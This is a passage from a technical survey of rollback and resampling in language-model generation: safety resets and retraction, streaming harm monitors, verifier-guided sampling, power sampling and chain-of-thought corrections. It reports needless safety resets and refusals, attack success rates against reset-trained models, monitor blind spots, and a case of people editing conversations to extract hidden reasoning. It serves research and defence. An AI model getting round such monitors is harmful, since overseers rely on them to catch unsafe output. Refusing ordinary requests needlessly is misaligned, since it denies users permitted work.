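The results were much better when the model wrote a self-criticism first. In a separate prompt, the program shows the model the request and its unsafe answer, and asks for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The self-criticism replaces the deleted tokens, and the model continues from there. The harmful rate fell to 4.53%. Quality, measured as the share of comparisons won against GPT-4o, fell from 58.3% with plain resampling to 56.0%.

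Most of this improvement did not require giving the model its earlier text. When the program inserted only the opening words of the apology, and the model continued without the separate prompt, the harmful rate was 6.09%. This achieved about 70% of the full improvement over plain resampling. The signal that something had gone wrong seems to have helped more than the details of the error.

The self-criticism complicates the distinction between rollback and withdrawal. The unsafe text u is gone from the context, but a remark c about it remains there and is visible to the reader. The model then samples the new text y from p(y | x, c), having written c after reading u.

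These results don't show whether keeping the unsafe text works better than deleting it, because neither group compared the two methods in the same model. Answers after a reset were almost always safe, while answers after a plain rollback often were not, but Zhang and colleagues trained their model to refuse after a reset, whereas Hu and colleagues used an existing model without further training. Mistakes left in view can also lead to further mistakes, as they did in the running-total task.

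Commercial services also treat the reader's text and the model's context separately. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier can stop a Claude model partway through an answer. The developer then has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation. If the turn stays in the context, the refusals continue.

### Recognising harm instead of preventing it

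Zhang and colleagues argue that it may be easier for a model to recognise an unsafe answer after writing part of it than to avoid starting one. Safety training can cover only a small share of the practically endless ways to phrase a harmful request. A request in an unfamiliar form may get past that training, but the answer will often still look like other harmful answers.

The best evidence for this comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, which compares models trained with reinforcement learning on the same rewards, with and without the ability to retract. The models that could not retract gave harmful answers to 22% to 25% of the LMSYS requests, compared with 1% or 2% for those that could. In another test, preventing a trained model from writing the retraction tokens raised its harmful rate from 1% to 18%. Most of the model's safety therefore came from withdrawing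 harmful text. Its first attempts were only somewhat safer than those of the instruction-tuned model, which had a harmful rate of 24%.

The gap is large, though neither comparison is perfect. The models without retraction do not appear to have been trained on the extra supervised examples, and blocking tokens that a model has learned to rely on puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

Learning to recover from unsafe text may also help a model avoid writing it. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning in a chain of thought. In one example from the paper, the original model complied immediately, while the trained model considered the request and refused without starting the harmful task. One example doesn't show how common this is.

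The argument applies less well to other kinds of mistake. Zhang and colleagues note that false statements and reasoning errors may be harder to recognise than unsafe text. This is consistent with Reviser's poor results on tokens that were wrong but plausible.

### False triggers

A model that can withdraw unsafe text will sometimes withdraw safe text too. The Llama model with resets used them in about half of its answers to harmful requests, although the comparison model gave an unsafe answer to only one request in twenty. If the two models' first attempts were about equally safe, roughly nine resets in ten were unnecessary. The true share may be lower, because training a model to recover could make it more willing to begin an unsafe answer. In one printed example, the model had already refused with "I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave" before it reset and refused again.

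The preference pairs may explain this, because every needless reset in the training data led to an unsafe answer. The model could learn to avoid the unsafe answer without learning to avoid the reset. Zhang and colleagues mention but did not try pairs in which a needless reset leads to another safe answer. The later reinforcement learning addresses the problem directly with a penalty of −0.5.

Needless resets slow responses more than they reduce quality. On the harmful requests, the first token of the final answer arrived about a second later on average, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On ordinary requests, the model almost never reset.

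Separate detectors have the same problem. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor that reads an answer as the model writes it and stops the answer after flagging a set number of tokens. Requiring more flagged tokens raised precision (the share of stopped answers that were harmful) from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful answers caught from 99% to 91%.

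These figures come from a dataset in which 44% of answers were harmful. They imply that, at the stricter setting, the monitor wrongly stops about 1.5% of harmless answers. If only one answer in a hundred were harmful, as might be true in a real service, the monitor would stop about 9 harmful answers and 15 harmless ones in every thousand, so around six in ten of its interventions would be mistakes. That share would be lower if everyday answers are easier to classify than those in the dataset, as they may be.

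### Text the reader has already seen

Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. Li and colleagues point out that if a check runs only on the complete answer, the service must either show the text immediately and take it back after people have read it, or delay the whole answer. Microsoft announced a filter for its Azure OpenAI Service that returns text immediately and checks it in parallel.

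Early detection reduces the amount of harmful text that reaches the reader. The monitor built by Li and colleagues caught about half of harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it caught them 18% of the way through. Some harmful text still reaches the reader unless the service also holds back the most recent tokens, as Hu and colleagues do.

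A program can hide a withdrawal only if it holds back at least as many tokens as the model withdraws. This suits short retractions, but a reset can withdraw everything, so a service would have to hold back the entire answer to be certain that nobody saw the unsafe part.

A longer delay also made rollback more effective. When Hu and colleagues allowed more attempts with a small buffer, the harmful rate levelled off at around 4.5%. Holding back more tokens instead lowered it to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. The longer delay probably helped because the program could return to a point before the answer had started to go wrong.

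### Dependence on the detector

All of these methods depend on a model to classify text as harmful. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to select the training pairs, choose the unsafe openings and score the results. If the classifier consistently misses a certain kind of harm, the trained model may never learn to withdraw such text, and the test will not reveal the failure.

Random errors by the critic seem to matter less than a consistent blind spot, because they can cancel out over many training examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* used a critic that was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-built examples. Replacing it with one that was 82% accurate raised the harmful rate on LMSYS requests only from 1–2% to 2–4%.

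Another weakness of Li and colleagues' monitor is its training labels. They labelled every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, and acknowledge that this misses subtler ways a text can do harm. They also warn that the monitor may miss types of harmful content absent from its training data.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test, because the attacker looks for cases that the training missed. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at least half the time against models without resets. Reset training lowered the success rate in every test, but it still ranged from 3% to 60%, and they considered all their models far from adequately robust. The retraction models did better in their own tests, where attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time.

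## Resampling: what the second attempt is drawn from

After a rollback, an unchanged model draws its new attempt from the same distribution as the old one, so it can make the same error again. This probably helps explain why plain rollback barely reduced harmful answers in Hu and colleagues' system. Methods that do better change the distribution, often in ways that affect more than the error.

### Four ways to avoid repeating an error

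Suppose a model has written "7 × 6 =" and gives "48" a probability of 60%, the correct "42" 30%, and ten other tokens 1% each. A program that deletes "48" and samples again will get "48" again 60% of the time. If it keeps redrawing until a verifier accepts the token, it needs 3.3 draws on average, and there is a 17% chance that the first five draws all fail.

The program could ban the rejected token by setting its probability to zero and scaling up the rest. Banning "48" raises the probability of "42" to 75%. This is safe here because no correct text continues from "48". When a token is only sometimes a mistake, banning it also removes the correct texts that continue from it.

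Raising the temperature makes a repeat less likely, but it does not favour the correct token. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results. "48" falls from 60% to 33%, "42" falls from 30% to 24%, and the ten unlikely tokens together rise from 10% to 43%. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter code model wrote test cases for a short Python function, while a program rolled back suspected errors. The number of distinct correct test cases, as a share of the number requested, fell from 64% to 44% when the temperature was raised from 1.0 to 1.2. That increase applied to the whole text, though, and raising the temperature only for the retry might do less harm.

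Going further back lets the model change the earlier choices that led to the error. Botta and colleagues tested this on strings of two kinds of bracket, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. They trained a small model on strings in which square brackets were rare, then had it complete strings that began with many of them. Ordinary sampling from just before an error produced a valid string 33% of the time. Going back one symbol further raised this to 37%, four symbols to 59%, and eight to 79%.

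Part of that gain is specific to the test. The openings were 25 to 31 symbols long and the full strings 32, so going back eight symbols always deleted some of the unusual opening that had caused the trouble. A chat service cannot delete part of a user's request in the same way.

The remaining option is to keep only the attempts that a verifier accepts. The output then depends on how much text the program redraws after each rejection.

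### A two-token example

Suppose a text consists of two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The second token makes the text valid with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. A verifier recognises valid texts without error.

The simplest procedure is rejection sampling, which draws both tokens, checks the result, and starts again from nothing if the text is invalid. The chance that one full attempt is accepted is

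Z = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The program therefore needs about 5.6 attempts (1/Z) on average, or 11.1 tokens. Valid texts starting with A and with B are equally likely, at 0.09 each, so half of the accepted texts start with A. In general, rejection sampling gives each valid text x the probability p(x)/Z. This is the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

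Now suppose that the program deletes only the second token after a rejection. The first token is never reconsidered, so 90% of the finished texts start with A. The average cost is

1 + 0.9 × (1/0.1) + 0.1 × (1/0.9) = 10.1 tokens

This is hardly cheaper than starting again, because the program spends most of its time trying to complete texts that start with A.

Another procedure bans the first token after a failed attempt, switches to the other first token, and redraws the second token until the text is valid. A third multiplies the model's probability for each first token by the known chance of success after that token. A and B then have equal weights, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, so the program picks each half the time.

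| Procedure | Finished texts that start with A | Average tokens drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Start again until valid | 50% | 11.1 |
| Redraw only the second token | 90% | 10.1 |
| Ban the first token after one failure | 10% | 3.8 |
| Weight the first token by its chance of success | 50% | 6.6 |

The best procedure depends on the purpose. A programmer who needs one working function may not care how the program found it, and the ban takes by far the least computation. Someone who wants a varied set of test cases, or wants to know what the model would write given that the result is valid, needs a procedure that produces the 50% figure. Filtering also changes the mix of texts. With rejection sampling, B starts a tenth of first drafts but half of the finished texts, so the finished texts can themselves be evidence of filtering.

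### Checking every token

Starting again from the beginning becomes impractical as texts get longer. Botta and colleagues give the example of a model that writes zeros and ones at random when only a string of all zeros is valid. For 20 digits, rejection sampling, which redraws the whole string after each failure, needs about 21 million tokens on average. A program that checks each digit as it appears and redraws only the wrong ones needs an average of 40.

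This method, token-by-token rejection, needs a process verifier, which judges unfinished texts. In the theory of Botta and colleagues, the verifier accepts a prefix if at least one valid text begins with it. That saves a great deal of work, but the verifier treats a prefix with one valid continuation the same as a prefix with thousands. In the two-token example, it would accept both A and B, so 90% of the texts would still start with A.

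Botta and colleagues prove that token-by-token rejection changes the output distribution even in a very simple case. Suppose a model writes three random binary digits and at least one has to be zero. Seven strings are valid, and rejection sampling produces each with probability 1/7. With token-by-token rejection, the verifier rejects only a third 1 after "11", so "11" is always followed by 0. The string "110" therefore has probability 1/4, and each of the others has probability 1/8.

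Their practical method adds backtracking. When the verifier rejects the newest token, the program deletes the last B tokens, including that one, refills all B positions greedily, and returns to ordinary sampling. It can do this at most Q times per text. Unlike the trained backspace described earlier, this requires no change to the model.

The greedy refill is an unusual choice. In the two-token example, if a single invalid token has the 0.9 probability after A, the refill would write A and then that invalid token every time. Botta and colleagues use it because their bracket model made errors mainly after unusual prefixes, and choosing the most probable tokens makes the prefix more typical. The greedy refill improved accuracy in their tests. It suits errors that come from an unlucky draw, but works poorly when the most probable tokens are wrong.

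The verifier was a single layer trained on the model's internal activity, using fewer than 900 labelled strings. On 10,000 new bracket openings with ordinary sampling, backtracking reduced the number of invalid strings from 462 to 200. When the model sampled only from the most probable tokens, which already removes many unlucky draws, backtracking reduced the number from 240 to 179.

On the Python task, the best setting scored 71.4%, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling and 66.3% for backtracking at random. The gain over ordinary sampling is only slightly larger than its standard error. It also depended on using rollbacks sparingly. With up to four rollbacks allowed per text, the score was 71.4% when the model went back only if the verifier assigned a very high probability to an error, but 67.6% when it went back whenever that probability was above 50%.

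### Why errors in the verifier build up

A better verifier would estimate the chance that a prefix leads to a valid text. Researchers call this estimate a value function. In the two-token example, the value is 0.1 after A, 0.9 after B, and 0.18 before any token, so Z is the value of the empty text. With exact values, a program can write from left to right without ever going back. It gives each candidate token a weight of

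p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

and this reproduces the distribution of rejection sampling.

Exact values are rarely available, so programs use a trained network to estimate them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in these estimates build up. In its example, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and a text is valid if it has no *c*, so *a* and *b* should be equally common among valid texts. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

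In a text of 100 letters, this bias is hard to notice because the number of a's varies by about 5 from text to text and the bias adds only 2.4. In a text of 10,000 letters, the bias adds about 238 and the normal variation is about 50, so almost none of the program's texts would look like they came from the correct distribution. The value estimates are no worse for the longer text, but the program applies the same small error 10,000 times instead of 100.

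Delay causes a different kind of failure. A verifier may detect a bad token only after the next one appears, as often happens with reasoning errors. Its estimates then don't help choose the current token, so a program gains nothing from the verifier unless it can go back.

### A random walk over prefixes

Rohatgi and colleagues designed a method that does go back, called VGB. It treats all possible texts as a tree. The empty text is the root, each prefix branches into its possible next tokens, and finished texts are the leaves. The program moves around this tree at random. From its current prefix, it gives these weights to the possible moves:

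- deleting the last token: V(prefix)
- adding a token: p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

The walk then picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. Half the time it stays where it is, a technicality that ensures it settles into a stable distribution. It adds tokens exactly as the left-to-right method does, and the only change is that it can also delete one.

When the values are exact, the weight for deleting a token equals the total weight for adding one, so the program goes back half the time. If the estimate for the current prefix is too high compared with those for its continuations, the program goes back more often, which corrects the mistake that brought it there. A verifier that reacts to an error one token late also becomes useful, because its low value then sends the program back.

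Suppose that, in the two-token example, the verifier estimates the value of A as 0.2 when it is really 0.1. A left-to-right program then starts two-thirds of its texts with A. VGB also visits A too often, but once there it goes back two times in three. In the long run, the walk crosses between any text and its parent at a rate proportional to p(text) × V(text). For a finished text, V is the final check, which is exact, so errors in earlier estimates don't affect the proportions of finished texts, and half of them start with A, as they should.

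Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for texts of any length. Suppose every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the final check is exact. The number of steps needed to get close to the correct distribution then grows with

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

where H is the length of the text and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The error in the estimates affects the running time, but it doesn't limit how accurate the final distribution can become. The proof builds on a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for sampling problems in computer science.

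Needing H² moves is a serious drawback. With exact values, the program is as likely to delete a token as to add one, so it takes an average of H² moves to first reach length H, or a million moves for a 1,000-token text. The program may also stop the walk partway through a text. Repeating the walk until it ends on a finished text raises the guaranteed bound to about H³, though Rohatgi and colleagues note that a known modification brings this back to H².

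Trained networks may also be badly wrong on a few prefixes, which the theorem does not allow. For estimates that are accurate only on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result. It guarantees only that most texts from the correct distribution do not become too rare, and the running time grows with H⁵.

In the experiments, the program stopped as soon as it reached a finished text instead of letting the walk settle. This is faster but brings back some of the bias. In the two-token example with the overestimated A, 57% of texts would start with A, compared with 67% under the left-to-right method and the correct 50%.

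Even so, VGB usually came closer to the correct distribution. On the a, b and c task with a trained value function, its advantage over the left-to-right method grew with the length of the text. On the bracket task, Rohatgi and colleagues compared it with methods that draw several short blocks and keep one. They tried many block lengths and numbers of candidates, and no setting beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. On the Python task, VGB's error in matching the correct distribution of test-case lengths was 70, compared with 92 for the left-to-right method, but the two were about equal on the other measures.

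Another experiment compared VGB with the usual way of writing a 32-token English sentence without the letter "e", which is to block every token that contains an "e" and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Blocking can force the model into an awkward phrase that it cannot leave, whereas VGB can back out. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent, and a larger language model assigned them higher probabilities. VGB needed no trained value function for this task, only a rough guess at how often the model would break the rule.

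These models were small and the texts short. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly required more computation, so it is still unclear whether VGB would be practical for a long answer from a large model.

### Power sampling

Power sampling needs no verifier. It uses the model's own probability for a whole text as a sign of quality. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the distribution

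q(x) = p(x)^α / Z_α

where p(x) is the probability of the full text x, α is greater than 1, and Z_α makes the probabilities add up to one. With α = 4, their usual setting, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α gives a different distribution from power sampling, because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose the token "a" has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while "b" has 0.6 and three equally likely ones. With α = 2, the weight of "a" is 0.4² = 0.16 in both methods. Low temperature gives "b" a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it picks "a" 31% of the time. Power sampling squares the probability of each full text first, which gives "b" a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it picks "a" 57% of the time. Power sampling gives more weight to a token that leads to one likely text than to a token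 that leads to many less likely ones.

Computing Z_α would require adding up every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that only compares pairs of texts. The program starts with a draft x and picks a random position in it. It keeps the text before that position and has the model write the rest again, which gives a new draft x′. It accepts the new draft with probability

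min{1, [p(x′)^α × r(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × r(x′ | x)]}

Here r(x′ | x) is the probability of getting x′ by rewriting x, and r(x | x′) is the probability of getting x by rewriting x′. If the program rejects x′, it keeps the old draft. Z_α appears in both q(x′) and q(x), so it cancels.

If the model rewrites at its normal temperature, the formula simplifies to min{1, (p(x′)/p(x))^(α−1)}. With α = 4, the program always accepts a draft more probable than the current one, and accepts a draft half as probable with probability 1/8. Karan and Du have the model rewrite at a temperature of 1/α, which makes good proposals more common. The powers of p then cancel, and acceptance depends on how concentrated the model's predictions were along the two versions.

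This is a form of rollback that doesn't require an error first. The program resamples part of the text, compares the two versions, and removes one from the context.

To avoid starting with a long and poor draft, the program builds the text in blocks of B tokens and makes N rewriting steps after adding each block. Each step rewrites half of the current text on average, so the total number of rewritten tokens for a text of length T is about

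N T² / (4B)

With N = 10, B = 192 and an average length of 679 tokens, this comes to about 6,000 tokens, or 8.84 times the length of the text. The formula leaves out the first draft and a smaller term in the sum. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) includes both and gets about 12 times the length. With the same settings, a text twice as long needs about four times as many rewritten tokens.

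### The original gains

Karan and Du compared power sampling with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling, and versions of the same models trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The scores are percentages of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
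|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Karan and Du emphasise power sampling's gains over ordinary sampling, which reach 51.9 points. Lowering the temperature alone provides 60% to 80% of the gain in every row, without extra computation. Power sampling adds a further 3 to 8 points on MATH500 and 6 to 15 on HumanEval.

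Some of the baselines also look doubtful. With ordinary sampling, the two Qwen models score the same as each other on HumanEval and on a science test. When Azizi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, it scored 64.0% with ordinary sampling, 72.0% at low temperature and 76.2% with power sampling. Power sampling therefore gained 12 points over ordinary sampling in their test, compared with 29 in the original. The reinforcement-learning version of Phi-3.5-mini did worse on HumanEval than the model it started from, so beating it is weak evidence for power sampling.

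Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike, so further attempts add little. Power sampling seems to avoid this. Karan and Du counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. By that measure, power sampling did better than reinforcement learning, and with many attempts it matched the original model.

The method relies on more probable texts being correct more often, which is not always true. In the two-token example, suppose each first token can be followed by only one valid token and one invalid token. The most probable text is then A followed by the invalid token, with probability 0.81. Power sampling with α = 4 would produce it almost every time and reduce the share of valid texts from 18% to 0.03%.

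For a related reason, power sampling can hurt voting, a common method that takes the most frequent final answer from several attempts. Suppose three different solutions reach the correct answer with probability 0.2 each, and one solution reaches a wrong answer with probability 0.4. The correct answer has 60% of the probability, but power sampling with α = 4 reduces its share to 16%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared votes among eight attempts with and without power sampling. Power sampling lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points, even though it could make a single attempt more likely to be right.

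### Making the rewrites count

Karan and Du's program rewrites from a random position, which wastes many attempts. If the choice of method comes at token 20 of a 600-token solution, only about one attempt in 30 starts early enough to change that choice, and the rest only rewrite details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, therefore favor positions where the entropy of the model's predictions has just jumped, because such jumps often mark a choice between several plausible continuations. They adjust the acceptance rule to account for this preference, so the target distribution stays the same.

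In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the number of steps needed grows with the number of such choices, not the number of tokens. In their experiments, the method did better than random cuts, and usually better than keeping the best of several ordinary samples drawn with the same total number of tokens. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also rewrite near high-entropy positions, and report that their method runs up to 12.6 times faster than the original method.

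Azizi and colleagues dropped the rewriting. Their program writes many candidates in parallel, tracks how well each fits the power distribution, and from time to time replaces poor candidates with copies of good ones. It took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for the rewriting method, and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) instead samples several continuations of each candidate token to estimate which tokens lead to probable texts. Since p(x)^α equals p(x) × p(x)^(α−1), power sampling is equivalent to weighting ordinary samples by p(x)^(α−1), which takes the place of a verifier's score. The average of this score over sampled continuations of a prefix is the prefix's value, as in a value function.

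### A replication on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the rewriting method on newer models and harder problems. They kept Karan and Du's settings (α = 4, with 16 blocks and 10 steps per block) and allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Besides MATH-500, they used AIME, a much harder mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Their baseline was ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so their gains are best compared with Karan and Du's gains over low-temperature sampling.

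| Model and test | Greedy | Sampling at 0.6 | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
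| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling gained 2 to 4 points over ordinary sampling, less than most of the gains Karan and Du reported. It was far behind reinforcement learning, whereas they had found it close. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. Over all 120 problems from 2022 to 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 9.9% with ordinary sampling, 10.9% with power sampling and 11.7% with greedy decoding. These differences are too small to rank the three methods. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%.

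On AIME, power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is probably because power sampling favors high-probability text, and repeated text has a high probability because it is easy to predict.

The exponent also has a stronger effect on long texts. If one text is 1% more probable per token than another, it is 2.7 times as probable after 100 tokens, and α = 4 raises that ratio to about 53. After 1,000 tokens, the ratio with α = 4 is more than 10¹⁷. A value of α that works for short answers may therefore be far too high for long ones.

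The results do not show whether the power distribution is a poor target for hard problems or whether ten rewriting steps per block are too few to reach it. Zhou and colleagues report gains on AIME 2026 with better-placed cuts, which suggests that the sampler is at least part of the problem. However, when Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried rewriting only where they expected the original and trained models to disagree most, the model solved 9.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling.

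The extra computation would probably have been better used for separate attempts. By Karan and Du's formula, these settings require about 16 times as much computation as ordinary sampling for an answer of 3,248 tokens, the average length for Qwen3-4B-Base. In the main experiment, taking the most frequent answer from 16 ordinary attempts solved 16.7% of the problems. A perfect verifier would have raised the score to 30%, the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 attempts was correct.

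The same paper shows how much a few tokens can matter. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the original model write solutions to AIME problems, and at each step they compared its most probable token with that of the version trained by reinforcement learning. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token instead. This solved 18.4% of the problems, nearly as many as the trained model solved alone.

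Making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. When the program also used the original model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed, the score was 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from tokens the original model did not rank first, so knowing where to intervene was not enough to find them.

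## Correction inside a chain of thought, and what thinking modes add

After a rollback, the model has only the context it had the first time. In a chain of thought, every token stays in the context and can help with later ones, but mistakes also stay and can lead to more mistakes. Recent research on corrections in a chain of thought is mostly about how often they change the answer and what inside the model triggers them.

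### Written tokens as memory and computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do before choosing a token. Each extra token brings another pass through the layers, all of which can use the intermediate results already written. A model that gets 7 × 6 wrong in a single step might get it right by writing "7 × 5 = 35, and 35 + 7 = 42", with the "35" serving as working memory.

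Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) show in *PENCIL* how much writing out reasoning can help. They trained small transformers to judge whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Half of the formulas had a solution, so guessing would score about 50%. On formulas with six variables, a model that answered directly scored 51%, and one that wrote out its reasoning scored 99%.

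Rollback adds neither memory nor computation. A verifier can pick out a right answer that the model sometimes gives, but it helps little if the model almost never gives that answer. Writing out the steps can make that answer likely.

### What "Wait" does

When a model writes "Wait, that is wrong", the mistake stays in the text and can still influence the next attempt. The correction works only if the model has learned to write something different after such words, because no program stops it from repeating the mistake.

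The word "wait" also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the model's answer during the chain of thought and finds that many uses of "wait" occur near a sudden jump in that probability. Before the jump, phrases such as "Wait, but in this case" extend or change the reasoning. After it, the model usually already has its solution, and "Wait, but let me double-check" introduces a check or a restatement. Several studies count phrases, which combines the two uses.

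Frequent corrections can be a sign that an attempt will end in a wrong answer. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer contained more revisions, and more of those revisions came in late bursts. The same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of model and dataset. The revisions may not have caused the errors, because a model that is already failing to solve a problem will probably revise more. Even so, a stopping rule based on this pattern did better than stopping every attempt at the same length, for limits between 2,000 and 8,000 words.

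### What thinking modes hide and keep

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, describes a model in thinking mode trying approaches, checking results and abandoning paths that fail. The abandoned paths stay in the context while the model writes its answer, and the customer pays for them.

The user never sees the raw reasoning. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default on its current models, an empty field. Both come with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning for the developer to send back in later requests. OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning either and returns a summary only on request, according to its *Reasoning models*. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 series, describes optional summaries and an encrypted signature. A summary may leave out a correction, which is one reason research on corrections relies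 on open models.

Older Claude models keep their reasoning only until the end of the turn, which can include several tool calls. When the user writes again, Anthropic's software removes the reasoning and leaves the answer. More recent models, starting with Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default.

OpenAI made a similar change. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says the model draws on reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while its predecessors used only the current turn's. *Using GPT-6* lists the same feature. Google asks developers who manage the conversation history themselves to return every block of thought unchanged. Google's *Thought signatures* explains that Gemini 3 needs the signatures to keep its full context between turns.

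| Company | What the user can see | What the model can use in later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary or nothing | All earlier thinking on recent models; none from earlier turns on older ones |
| OpenAI | A summary on request | All earlier reasoning by default on GPT-5.6; none from earlier turns by default on older models |
| Google (Gemini 3) | A summary on request | Earlier thoughts, which the developer or Google's server returns in encrypted form |

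On the newer models, a mistake the model made and corrected in its hidden reasoning can therefore stay in its context for the rest of the conversation. Developers can switch this off, and OpenAI recommends doing so when the earlier reasoning no longer matters.

For some Claude models, Anthropic also checks whether anything before a block of thinking has changed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, if a developer edits an earlier message, the instructions or the list of tools, the request fails or the software drops the thinking that follows the edit. In a support article of the same title, Anthropic explains that people could otherwise edit the conversation to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, which they could then use to train other models. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to new accounts on several other models.

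Under this rule, a developer can still roll back from the end of a conversation, because everything before the remaining thinking stays the same. A deletion in the middle invalidates all the thinking after it, just as it invalidates the later entries in a KV cache. Anthropic also tells developers who remove personal data or secrets from a conversation to remove all the thinking written after that material, because it may repeat the removed text or depend on it.

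### Wrong answers the model could have caught

Models often leave a mistake uncorrected even when they have the knowledge to catch it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested three ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, put each one back at the start of the model's turn, and let the model continue.

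The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question. Between 77% and 99% of the retracted answers were in fact wrong.

To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from a model's internal activity, to distinguish right from wrong answers on three unrelated question sets. They then applied it just after the model had given its own answer. The probe was poor at predicting whether the answer was right but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. They call what it measures the model's momentary belief. By this measure, the models usually treated their wrong answers as right while writing them, although they could answer the follow-up questions correctly.

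They then tested whether this signal causes retraction by taking the average difference in internal activity between right and wrong answers and adding or subtracting it at the last token of a new answer. Shifting the activity towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of the time, and shifting it towards "right" reduced retractions to nearly zero. The 70% covers all answers, including right ones, so the shift made the models retract more often without making them better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

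Part of the effect comes from the model continuing to write after its answer. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after its answer 74% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time after the push towards "wrong". With the push, it often added a detail such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the conflict. Qwen2.5-7B almost never stopped immediately, yet it retracted only 11% of its wrong answers to these questions, so stopping early can't fully explain why models fail to retract. Yang and Jia found that the push also increased the model's attention to the answer and changed the values stored for it.

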